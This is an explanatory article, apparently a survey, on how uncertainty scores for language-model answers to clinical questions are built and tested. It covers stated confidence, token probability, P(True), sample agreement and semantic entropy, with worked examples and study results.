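# Estimating uncertainty in free-text clinical answers from language models

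## What an uncertainty estimate for a clinical answer is and how it is tested

An uncertainty estimate is a score given with a language model's answer that should indicate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A language model writes by picking one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from a probability distribution, and this process can produce false sentences that are as fluent as true ones. This matters in practice because AI tools are already widely used in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure of over 40 million people a day using ChatGPT for health questions, and a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians.

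*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health assistant on written patient cases. In one case, a patient had an asthma attack that needed emergency care, but the assistant recommended less urgent care. Its explanation identified the warning sign, mildly raised carbon dioxide, and correctly described it as an early sign of poor ventilation. It then argued that the findings did not prove respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The answer is specific and calm and cites the right evidence, so a reader would almost have to know the correct answer already to spot the error.

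Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 emergency responses that understated the urgency. The assistant made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection). A usable warning would therefore have to differ between the asthma answer and the stroke answer, which a standing notice to consult a doctor does not. The warning would also need a scale with a known meaning, so that whoever sets the rule for human review can work out how many errors it will miss, and it would have to appear rarely enough that people keep reading it.

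### Why free text is harder than multiple choice

A multiple-choice question has four or five possible answers, and a program can read the probability that the model assigns to each letter. A free-text answer can be any string of text, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the answer's length, as Testoni and Calixto (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of uncertainty methods on clinical questions.

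Differently worded answers can mean the same thing. A model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is uncertain only about phrasing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also gives an example of answers that look alike but differ in meaning. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. Because these differ by only one letter, a measure of textual similarity would rate them as nearly identical.

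Grouping answers by meaning helps, but it takes judgement. In another of their examples, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and so reported uncertainty where there was arguably none. "Pneumonia" and "pneumococcal pneumonia" pose the same problem, since whether they count as one answer depends on what the clinician plans to do next.

Some answers are only partly right. Savage, Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, note that a treatment question often has several semi-correct options and one best choice. A longer answer can name the right drug at the wrong dose. Most of the metrics below require a score of 1 or 0 for each answer, so someone has to decide whether a partly right answer counts as correct.

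### Model uncertainty, error and clinical uncertainty

A model's uncertainty is a property of its outputs. The model is uncertain if it would answer differently when run again, or if it spreads its probability over many possible outputs. Error is a mismatch between the answer and the truth. Clinical uncertainty comes from the case, where the history may be incomplete or medicine may have no settled answer. People easily confuse the three, partly because two of them are called "uncertainty", but in practice they don't always occur together.

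Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Any method that only checks whether the model repeats its answer will assign these consistent errors the same low uncertainty as consistently correct answers.

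A model can also be uncertain when its answer is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different sources of uncertainty affect these scores, found that questions with several valid answers raised the scores of correct answers into the range of incorrect ones. If any of three antibiotics would be suitable, for example, variation between the model's answers doesn't indicate an error.

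In the remaining mismatch, the case is unclear but the model is confident. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" in *Mind the Ambiguity*, with no information about who is asking or what hurts. They define the uncertainty in such a question as the entropy of the underlying distribution of answers, which measures how widely probability is spread. They expect a model's answers to vary accordingly. However, in *Why Don't You Know?* the models tended to settle on one arbitrary reading of an ambiguous question, so their repeated answers mostly agreed and the uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers. For some models, asking them to state their confidence detected such ambiguity better.

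There is a formal way to divide uncertainty in the question from ignorance in the model, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out. Imagine many models with different weights $\theta$, all plausible given the same training data. For a question $x$ and answer $y$,

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

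The left side is the total entropy $H$ of the models' pooled answer. The first term on the right is the average spread within each model, called aleatoric uncertainty, and the last is how much the models disagree, called epistemic uncertainty. More training data can in principle reduce the disagreement, but not the uncertainty caused by a detail the patient left out.

A hospital, however, has one model with one set of weights. With a single model, the formula's disagreement term is zero, so any uncertainty due to missing knowledge is counted as noise in the question. The distinction matters because an underspecified question should be clarified with the patient, while missing knowledge calls for consulting a reference work or a colleague. Most studies in this field don't separate the two and test only how well a score predicts error.

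### Discrimination, calibration and the metrics

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers collect many answers with their confidence scores, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the marks with the scores. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the observed share of correct answers. According to Savage and colleagues, calibration matters clinically because a physician may settle on one diagnosis while others still have a sizable chance of being correct if answers scored at 99% are right only 80% of the time.

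The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 statements in a set of summaries are false, and a detector flags 16 of them along with 98 of the 980 correct ones. It catches 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of only 10%, but 98 of the 114 statements it flags are correct. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) shows this problem more clearly because it tracks precision, the share of flagged statements that are false, as the threshold changes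 to catch more errors. Its chance level is the share of all statements that are false, here 0.02, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret unless that share is also reported.

For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps weighted by the number of answers. As *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, with $n$ answers in bins $B_b$,

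$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-Y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both measures. Selective prediction means withholding the answers with the lowest confidence, or referring them to a person, and measuring accuracy on the rest. This is closer to how a clinic would use a score. Farquhar and colleagues repeat the measurement at many thresholds and report the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions refused.

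If a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and assigns each a confidence of 90%, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the model assigns 60% to every answer instead, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. The last row of the table adds an invented model that assigns 95% to every correct answer and 85% to every incorrect one.

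| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy after withholding the 40 lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 60% on average |
| 60% to all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 60% on average |
| 95% to right answers, 85% to wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 100% |

The constant 60% matches the accuracy of the batch, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for triage because it doesn't indicate which 40 answers need checking. The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the three and a worse Brier score than the constant, yet it is the only one that would help a reviewer. Its fault is also easier to repair, because anybody with a set of graded cases could relabel 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". Relabelling would not help the constant, which gives every answer the same score.

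The Brier score combines the two properties. Lin and colleagues describe how it splits into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on overall accuracy. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. The constant 90% estimate adds a miscalibration penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 and gets no credit, so its score is 0.33. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses the Brier score as its main measure but does not treat it as a pure measure of calibration, so it also reports ECE and AUROC.

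Real methods can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested uncertainty scores on multiple-choice questions about medical images. A score based on the probability of the answer label was among the best at discrimination on 11 of 12 models, but on several of them it was among the worst calibrated. The value of ECE also depends on how many bins the researchers use and where they draw the edges. Lin and colleagues cite work in which that choice changed the ranking of methods, so small differences in ECE between studies deserve little weight.

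### Four families of methods and the access they need

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is, and it requires only the model's text output. Sample consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with the most common one, or another measure of their similarity. It also requires only text, but the model must answer the question several times. Semantic entropy groups the repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its standard form uses token probabilities, while its discrete form uses only the number of answers in each group. A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness or uncertainty from the model's hidden states, which are the vectors of internal activations it computes at each layer for each token. It requires access to those activations and labelled examples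 for training.

Most comparisons also include token probability, a score that combines the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It takes almost no extra computation if the vendor exposes those probabilities.

Access to the model often determines the choice of method before accuracy is considered. Farquhar and colleagues devised the discrete form of semantic entropy because GPT-4's output probabilities and hidden states were unavailable when they ran their experiments. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can use any of the four families of methods. A hospital that rents a closed model may get only the text, and then it has to run the model several times per question. Savage and colleagues drew 15 answers per question, and Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.

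### Who decides that an answer is correct

Every metric above takes the marks of right and wrong as given, and the studies obtain them in quite different ways.

In automatically scored benchmarks, a program compares the answer with a key. Testoni and Calixto had models write a long answer that included the letter of the chosen option in square brackets, then extracted the letter. For the 5 to 6% of responses that broke the format, a small language model mapped the text to an option, and it matched human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled cases. This method takes little work and is repeatable, but it scores only the letter, so an answer with the right letter counts as correct even if it also contains a dangerous statement.

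In expert-graded studies, clinicians judge whether answers are correct. Savage and colleagues had two blinded physicians grade each open-ended answer against a reference, and a third settled disagreements. The graders agreed 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, a medical student trained by two senior radiologists reviewed the answers first and referred doubtful cases to them. An answer counted as correct if its clinical meaning matched the reference, whatever its wording.

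"Correct" has a narrower meaning in studies of clinical summaries. Annotators compare each statement with the patient's record and count it as correct if the record supports it, even if the record itself is mistaken. Training experiments need marks on far more answers than physicians could read, so they tend to use automatic checks.

The rule used to mark answers can bias comparisons between uncertainty methods. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) traced one such bias to answer length. Some automatic rules make errors that vary with length, and some uncertainty scores vary with length too, so a score can seem to predict mistakes only because it and the marking errors both depend on length. Using another language model as the judge reduced this bias and agreed better with human graders, although the result still depends on the choice of judge and prompt.

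Physicians are also an imperfect standard. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations in which physicians marked AI responses against written criteria. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement (odds ratio 2.55), whereas genuine medical ambiguity made no difference (1.01). This surprising result suggests that fuller case descriptions would improve the marks more than avoiding contested medicine would, though the effect explained only about 3% of the variance.

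They also found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on the borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, since a response that half the graders pass is one they disagree on, but a weaker pattern remained when the analysis left out the case's own grades. Borderline answers are probably also the ones a clinician would most want to be warned about. Noisy grades also lower any method's score. If graders mislabelled one answer in ten at random in the example of 60 right and 40 wrong answers, an estimate that separated the two groups perfectly would get an AUROC of about 0.89.

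## Estimates from the model's output: stated confidence, token probability, agreement and semantic entropy

The methods below use only the model's text and, where available, its token probabilities. As a running example, suppose a clinician describes a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, asks the model for the most likely diagnosis, and gets the answer "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the arteries of the lung).

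### Stated confidence

In one-step prompting, the instruction asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 in the same reply, and a program extracts the number. In two-step prompting the model answers first, and a second prompt then shows the question and the answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. If $x$ is the question, $\hat y$ the answer and $x'$ the second prompt, the two scores are

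$$c_{\text{one-step}}=\text{LLM}(x),\qquad c_{\text{two-step}}=\text{LLM}(x',\hat y)$$

where LLM(·) stands for the number in the reply. A variant asks for several candidate diagnoses with a confidence for each, so that alternatives are on the page before the numbers are.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, ran these prompts and a dozen other methods on short factual questions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 48% of the questions that had a single right answer. Its one-step confidence averaged 95% and its two-step confidence 64%. The two-step prompt also improved discrimination, from an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.67, which is still weak.

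One-step confidence is usually a high, round number such as 90 or 95. The model picks this number from a distribution over next tokens, as it does the rest of the reply, without comparing it with a record of past mistakes. The numbers may be round because people tend to write confidences such as 80, 90 or 95, and hardly ever 83, and models trained on their text reproduce the habit. They may be high because people seldom write out an answer that they think is probably wrong. Both explanations are conjecture, and they don't settle how much of the effect comes from later training.

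Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which adds to the problem because the model always writes the most likely token. If it gives "95" a probability of 0.5 and "70" a probability of 0.4, it writes 95, just as it would if "95" had a probability of 0.99. Many answers then share the same score. For example, if 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones get a score of 95, then 56% of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied at 95, and the score does no better than chance on those pairs.

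### Token probability and P(True)

The probability of a whole answer $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. In logarithms,

$$\log P(s\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

The sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It shrinks with every token, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Dividing its logarithm by the number of tokens $N$ gives the mean log-probability. Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of the negative of that mean. A third option is to use the probability of the least likely token.

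An invented example shows how they differ. A treatment answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95, and the third token states the dose. The model then adds 16 routine tokens, each with probability 0.99.

| Answer | Sequence likelihood | Mean (geometric) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Same four plus 16 routine tokens | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

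The mean rises from 0.69 to 0.92, although the dose is as uncertain as before. The minimum still comes from the dose, but in another answer the least likely token might reflect a harmless choice between "start" and "give". Farquhar and colleagues used the mean because it worked in practice, though they concede it has little theoretical justification.

All three scores also measure the probability of one string. The model splits its probability for a single diagnosis among "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung", so each string has a lower probability than the diagnosis itself.

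The relationship between the score and correctness can even reverse when the model's settings change. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without first writing out a chain of reasoning, using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter version, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. One possible reason is that after a long chain of reasoning, the final answer mostly repeats a conclusion already reached, so its tokens are likely whether or not the reasoning was sound. A hospital therefore could not use a threshold set in one mode for the other.

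P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, puts a question to the model about its own answer. A second prompt shows the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of the token "True":

$$c_{P(\text{True})}=P(\text{“True”}\mid x',\hat y)$$

P(True) resembles two-step stated confidence, but it reads the probability from the token distribution, so it can distinguish 0.97 from 0.91 when the model might write 95 for both. In the version Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt also lists several sampled answers as brainstormed alternatives and opens with up to 20 worked examples whose correct labels are known. Where token probabilities were unavailable, they ran the prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the estimate.

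On the same questions as before, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the plain form of P(True) and 0.76 with a list of alternatives. Estimating the probability by repeated sampling lowered these figures to 0.68 and 0.63, perhaps because a limited number of true-or-false replies can't distinguish between probabilities close to 1. P(True) was also overconfident, averaging 79% without the alternatives and 88% with them, at the same accuracy of 48%.

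### Agreement between repeated answers

To measure agreement, a program sends the same question $M$ times and counts how many of the answers $y_i$ match the most common one, $\tilde y$:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i\equiv\tilde y\,]$$

The sign $\equiv$ means "gives the same answer", and most of the difficulty lies in deciding when that holds.

Althoubi drew eight samples per question, and Wang and colleagues drew 20. Even ten samples are few for a decision about an individual patient. Suppose the model answers "pulmonary embolism" 60% of the time in the long run. Across batches of ten samples, the share giving that answer has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A rule that flags any share below 0.7 would pass this question in 38% of batches and flag it in the rest. With 20 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.11.

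Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the model picks each token. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated answers all match and agreement is 1 whatever the question. If the diagnosis comes down to a single token, temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. Three diagnoses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1 would then have 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5. A threshold therefore applies only at the temperature used to set it. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at 1 and found that the details of sampling had little effect on how well the method worked. The answer they graded was a separate one, drawn at 0.1.

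One of three common ways to judge whether two answers are the same is to use a second language model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers. It agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on 300 of its judgements, two thirds about sameness and the rest about correctness.

Alternatively, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector of numbers, and the program compares the vectors, usually by the angle between them. This takes little compute and gives a graded similarity, but Wang and colleagues avoided it because it can't reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a similar answer with a different meaning. In medicine, such an answer might name the wrong side of the body or a drug with a similar name.

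The third way uses entailment, where one sentence logically implies another. Two answers count as the same if each entails the other, given the question. "Pneumococcal pneumonia" entails "pneumonia" but not vice versa, so this rule puts them in separate groups. For some long texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that requires entailment in only one direction, as long as neither answer contradicts the other. This rule would put the two pneumonia answers in the same group. The strict rule suits a question about which antibiotic to give, while the looser rule suits a question about whether to order a chest X-ray.

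Answers can also be weighted by their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues found no gain from this, with an AUROC of 0.80 both with and without the weights. The weights have little effect if the model gives nearly every sample a confidence of 95. Althoubi tested seven kinds of confidence-weighted voting in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none chose the right answer significantly more often than a plain majority vote.

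### Semantic entropy step by step

Agreement depends only on the largest group of answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the sizes of all the groups. Its starting point is the ordinary entropy of the model's output, which adds up over every possible string $s$:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\ln P(s\mid x)$$

The entropy over answer strings is zero if one string has all the probability, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It treats "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" as different outcomes, although they mean the same thing.

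The program first samples several answers, then groups them by meaning. It takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If each entails the other, it adds the answer to that group, and if no group matches, it starts a new one. One comparison per group is enough if A matching B and B matching C always means that A matches C. An entailment model doesn't guarantee this, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

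The third step adds up the probabilities in each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Ordinary entropy then splits exactly into two parts, the entropy over meanings and the average entropy of the wording within each meaning:

$$H(x)=\text{SE}(x)+\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,H(s\mid c,x)$$

Semantic entropy keeps the first part and drops the second.

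Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so the sums cover only the sampled answers. In the likelihood-weighted form, the program adds up the token-based probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities, which could add up to more than 1 without this rescaling. Suppose three sampled answers are "pulmonary embolism" at 0.4, "PE" at 0.2 and "pneumonia" at 0.2. The two groups have totals of 0.6 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56.

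The count-based form, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group instead:

$$P(c\mid x)\approx\frac{n_c}{M}$$

The same three answers then give shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues found that this form performed about as well.

Now suppose that ten samples for the chest-pain case contain pulmonary embolism six times, pneumonia three times and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) once. The count-based entropy is

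$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\text{ nats}$$

and the agreement is 0.6. The table compares this with other ways in which ten answers could fall into groups.

| Group sizes | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

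Three of the rows have the same agreement, but their entropy ranges from 0.67 to 1.23. It isn't obvious which should worry a clinician most. Six answers for embolism and four for pneumonia leave two plausible diagnoses that a scan could distinguish. With five different diagnoses, there is no clear second choice, and the higher entropy indicates more uncertainty. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the diagnoses are, so a 6–4 split between two harmless conditions scores the same as one between a harmless condition and a lethal one.

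The row with 3, 3, 3 and 1 shows the original case after a grouping error. If the six embolism answers are three of "PE" and three of "pulmonary embolism", and the entailment model fails to match the abbreviation to the full term, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31. The extra 0.42 (0.6 × ln 2) comes from differences in wording, which grouping should have removed. Agreement is affected more, falling from 0.6 to 0.3, and embolism no longer leads pneumonia. Clinical text contains many abbreviations, so it is worth checking for this error before setting a threshold.

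### How well semantic entropy detected errors, and what changed later

The 2024 *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, web searches, school mathematics and the life sciences. Six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in one sentence. The researchers removed the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. GPT-4 marked the answers against the reference answers.

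Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.70 for P(True), 0.69 for ordinary entropy, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with size, and the researchers thought it might match semantic entropy in more capable models. They also extended semantic entropy to longer texts by applying it claim by claim.

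The biomedical dataset was BioASQ, from a yearly challenge in life-science question answering. One question asks for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. Llama 2 70B answered that STARD10 regulates the mTOR signalling pathway. When resampled, the model gave the protein a role in the cell's skeleton, meiotic recombination and lipid metabolism. All of these answers were fluent and specific, but their meanings differed, so the semantic entropy was high and the method flagged the answer.

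The 0.79 is an average over the five datasets, so it doesn't measure performance on biomedical questions alone. The paper reports results for individual datasets in the supplement. BioASQ questions also differ from clinical ones, since the function of a protein, for example, doesn't depend on a patient's history.

Later researchers have mostly worked on two weaknesses, the number of samples needed and the all-or-nothing grouping. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) replaces the plain estimate with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior expectation and updates it with each sample, and draws more samples for harder questions. This approach matched the AUROC of the 2024 method with 59% of the samples.

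Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, object that flat groups lose the relations between answers. Their method compares every ordered pair of answers with an entailment model and gives each pair the weight

$$w=p_{\text{entailment}}+\tfrac12\,p_{\text{neutral}}$$

so two answers can be partly alike, as "pneumonia" and "pneumococcal pneumonia" are. It then arranges the answers in a tree of groups and subgroups and measures the entropy of the tree. With a single level and a suitable choice of weights, the result equals semantic entropy. They tested it on newer models, with BioASQ among the datasets, and report better results than semantic entropy and the other baselines over 24 combinations of model and dataset.

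*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, had similar results when it tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. The two best methods overall also use pairwise similarities without fixed groups. One of them, Deg, is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. If pairs within the same group have similarity 1 and all other pairs 0, the 6–3–1 case gives 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. However, the ranking of methods changed with the type of task, and none of the tasks was medical.

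### Consistent errors

These refinements all measure variation between answers more precisely, but they still rely on the model's answers varying when it is likely to be wrong. A model can repeat the same wrong answer consistently, or give varying answers when it is likely to be right.

If the patient with chest pain has a tear in the aorta, but all ten sampled answers are "pulmonary embolism", the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. A better way of grouping the answers wouldn't help, because they are all the same.

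In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They called an error consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The low temperature probably raised the count, since some of these errors would have given samples with different meanings at a temperature of 1.

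They then tested several estimates on four mid-sized models, separately for each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two datasets.

| Estimate | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

The result for semantic entropy on consistent errors follows almost directly from how those errors were defined. The researchers selected errors that did not vary across answers, so semantic entropy, which measures variation, gives them the lowest possible uncertainty. Correct answers can only get the same score or a more uncertain one. The drop for P(True) and token probability is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. P(True) held up best of the three in most of the tests, and it is the only one that uses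 a model's judgement of the answer.

Consistent errors also differ from model to model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Asking a second, unrelated model should therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling misses, at least on questions of this kind. Both models would be more likely to share a misconception that is common in medical writing.

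Models that write out their reasoning add to the difficulty. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, this is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose that embolism is correct in the chest-pain case and that six of the ten answers name it. $C$ is then 1 if the four wrong answers all agree, 0.5 if they split 3 and 1, and 0 if they all differ. In all ten comparisons using Qwen3, $C$ was higher with reasoning switched on than off. For example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. The tests were not clinical, but they isolate the effect of reasoning well because the model's weights were the same in both conditions.

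Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A clinic would therefore see fewer errors, but agreement between samples would be less likely to reveal those that did occur.

### Questions with several right answers

Sampled answers can also differ because more than one is correct, as is often the case with treatment questions. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, 12 are ibuprofen, six are acetaminophen (paracetamol) and two are wrong. If the model shows the user acetaminophen, only 30% of the samples agree with it, although 90% are correct. If the two wrong answers match each other, the proportions are the same as in the 6–3–1 example, and the semantic entropy is again 0.90. Here it mostly reflects a choice between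 two suitable drugs, rather than real doubt about the diagnosis as in the chest-pain case.

To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Each question asks for one example, such as a person who won a given award between two dates, and widening the dates adds right answers without changing the rest of the wording. Ten annotators checked the underlying facts. The researchers tested 15 methods on nine models from four families. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B, where entropy $H$ is converted to a confidence of $e^{-H}$.

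| Method | Average confidence, one right answer | Average confidence, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one-step | 95% | 92% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Stated, two-step | 64% | 54% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Token probability (mean) | 78% | 71% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 79% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Agreement | 51% | 36% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 61% | 45% | 0.79 | 0.73 |

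Accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on questions with six, because the questions became easier. Confidence fell under every method, most steeply under agreement and semantic entropy. Because accuracy rose while confidence fell, the AUROC was lower on the mixed set.

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being able to name more of the right answers, so it alternates among more of them. If this explanation is correct, agreement would fall even further in better models when a question has several right answers.

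P(True) was steadier when the prompt listed alternative answers, and its average stayed at 88% regardless of the number of right answers. This is because checking whether ibuprofen is suitable doesn't require choosing between ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Its AUROC on the mixed questions was 0.71, still lower than that of plain agreement.

Their remedy, semantic confidence aggregation, adds up the token-based probabilities of all the sampled answers whose group exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

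$$\text{Conf}=\sum_{c:\,P(c)>\tau}P(c),\qquad P(c)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)$$

Unlike semantic entropy, this method doesn't rescale the totals to sum to 1, so it gives a high score to a model that puts high probability on both ibuprofen and acetaminophen, and a low score to one that spreads its answers over many improbable names. Setting the threshold to zero worked equally well, so in practice the method needs no grouping.

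It scored 0.77 on the mixed questions, compared with 0.75 for agreement, and the two scored about the same on questions with one right answer. The gain is small, and the method has limits that matter in a clinic. It requires token probabilities. The sum counts repeated answers more than once and can exceed 1, so it ranks questions but isn't a probability of being correct. Each question gets only one score, so if the samples mix two good drugs with a dangerous one that also has a high probability, all three get the same high score. Raw probabilities also shrink as answers get longer, which is a much bigger problem for a paragraph of advice than for the name of a drug. Wang and colleagues tested only short factual answers and left longer text for future work.

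A more specific prompt can remove some of this variety. "Which first-line antibiotic does the local guideline recommend for this patient?" has fewer right answers than "What should I give?", so disagreement between samples is more likely to mean that some are wrong. The prompt has to be specific before sampling starts, because none of these scores can distinguish varied answers that are all good from a mix of good and bad ones.

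### What each method costs

The methods differ most in how many times the model has to run. The table shows how many runs each method needs beyond generating the answer, assuming ten samples grouped by two-way entailment.

| Method | Extra model runs | Entailment checks | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one-step | 0 | 0 | No |
| Stated, two-step | 1 | 0 | No |
| Token probability | 0 | 0 | Yes |
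| P(True) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| P(True) with ten alternatives | 11 | 0 | Yes |
| Agreement | 10 | 18 to 90 | No |
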